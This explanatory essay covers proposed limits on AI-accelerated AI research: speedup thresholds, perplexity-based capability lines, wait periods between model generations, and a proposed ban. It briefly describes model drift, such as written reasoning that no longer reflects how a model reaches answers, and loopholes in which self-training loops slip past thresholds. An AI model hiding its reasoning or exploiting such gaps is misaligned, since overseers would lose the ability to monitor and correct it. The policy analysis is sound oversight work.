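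An arbitrary line can still be useful. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49, but a speed limit of 50 gives drivers a clear rule that the police can enforce. The limit should be low enough to leave a margin for error. By that standard, a twofold acceleration is a reasonable line, because it comes well before the fivefold speedup that OpenAI calls Critical.

A line works only if the policy specifies what to do when the evidence is unclear. METR's interval for Anthropic's speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have had to act under a rule that applied until the company could show that the speedup was below two, but not under one that applied only after somebody had shown it was above two. OpenAI followed the more cautious rule with Astra when it began to restrict the model because it thought the model might be at the Critical level. If companies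 used that rule for research acceleration too, the exact position of the line would matter less.

### New kinds of line

At the end of November both companies proposed lines that would apply to the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) suggests basing capability thresholds mainly on perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over n tokens

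perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can still monitor the model. Such a test could reveal some kinds of drift, such as written reasoning that no longer reflects how a model reaches its answers.

Perplexity is a poor measure of progress in self-training loops, however. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admitted the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Many recent gains from self-training are of this kind. A model that practised on problems it had written could become much better at mathematics, programming and AI research without getting better at predicting ordinary text, and so never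 reach the line.

Anthropic's chief executive wants to limit how quickly each model can help build the next. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

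The length of the wait would greatly affect a fast loop. If each model could produce its successor in four weeks, as in OpenAI's example of Critical ability, a company could go through about 13 generations in a year without a wait. A 14-day wait after each generation would reduce that to almost nine, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to three or four. A wait would not require anyone to calculate how much of the acceleration came from AI, and it would give developers time to look for drift before a model influenced its successor, even if capability was growing slowly.

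The effect of the wait that Anthropic plans to try depends on what counts as a new model. The wait begins when training ends, so a system like Absolute Zero could go through hundreds of rounds of self-improvement in a single training run before the wait began. To slow that kind of loop, a rule would also have to require checks during training.

Some politicians think slowing development is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the choice about how fast to approach the danger, but somebody would still have to measure systems to decide which were too powerful.
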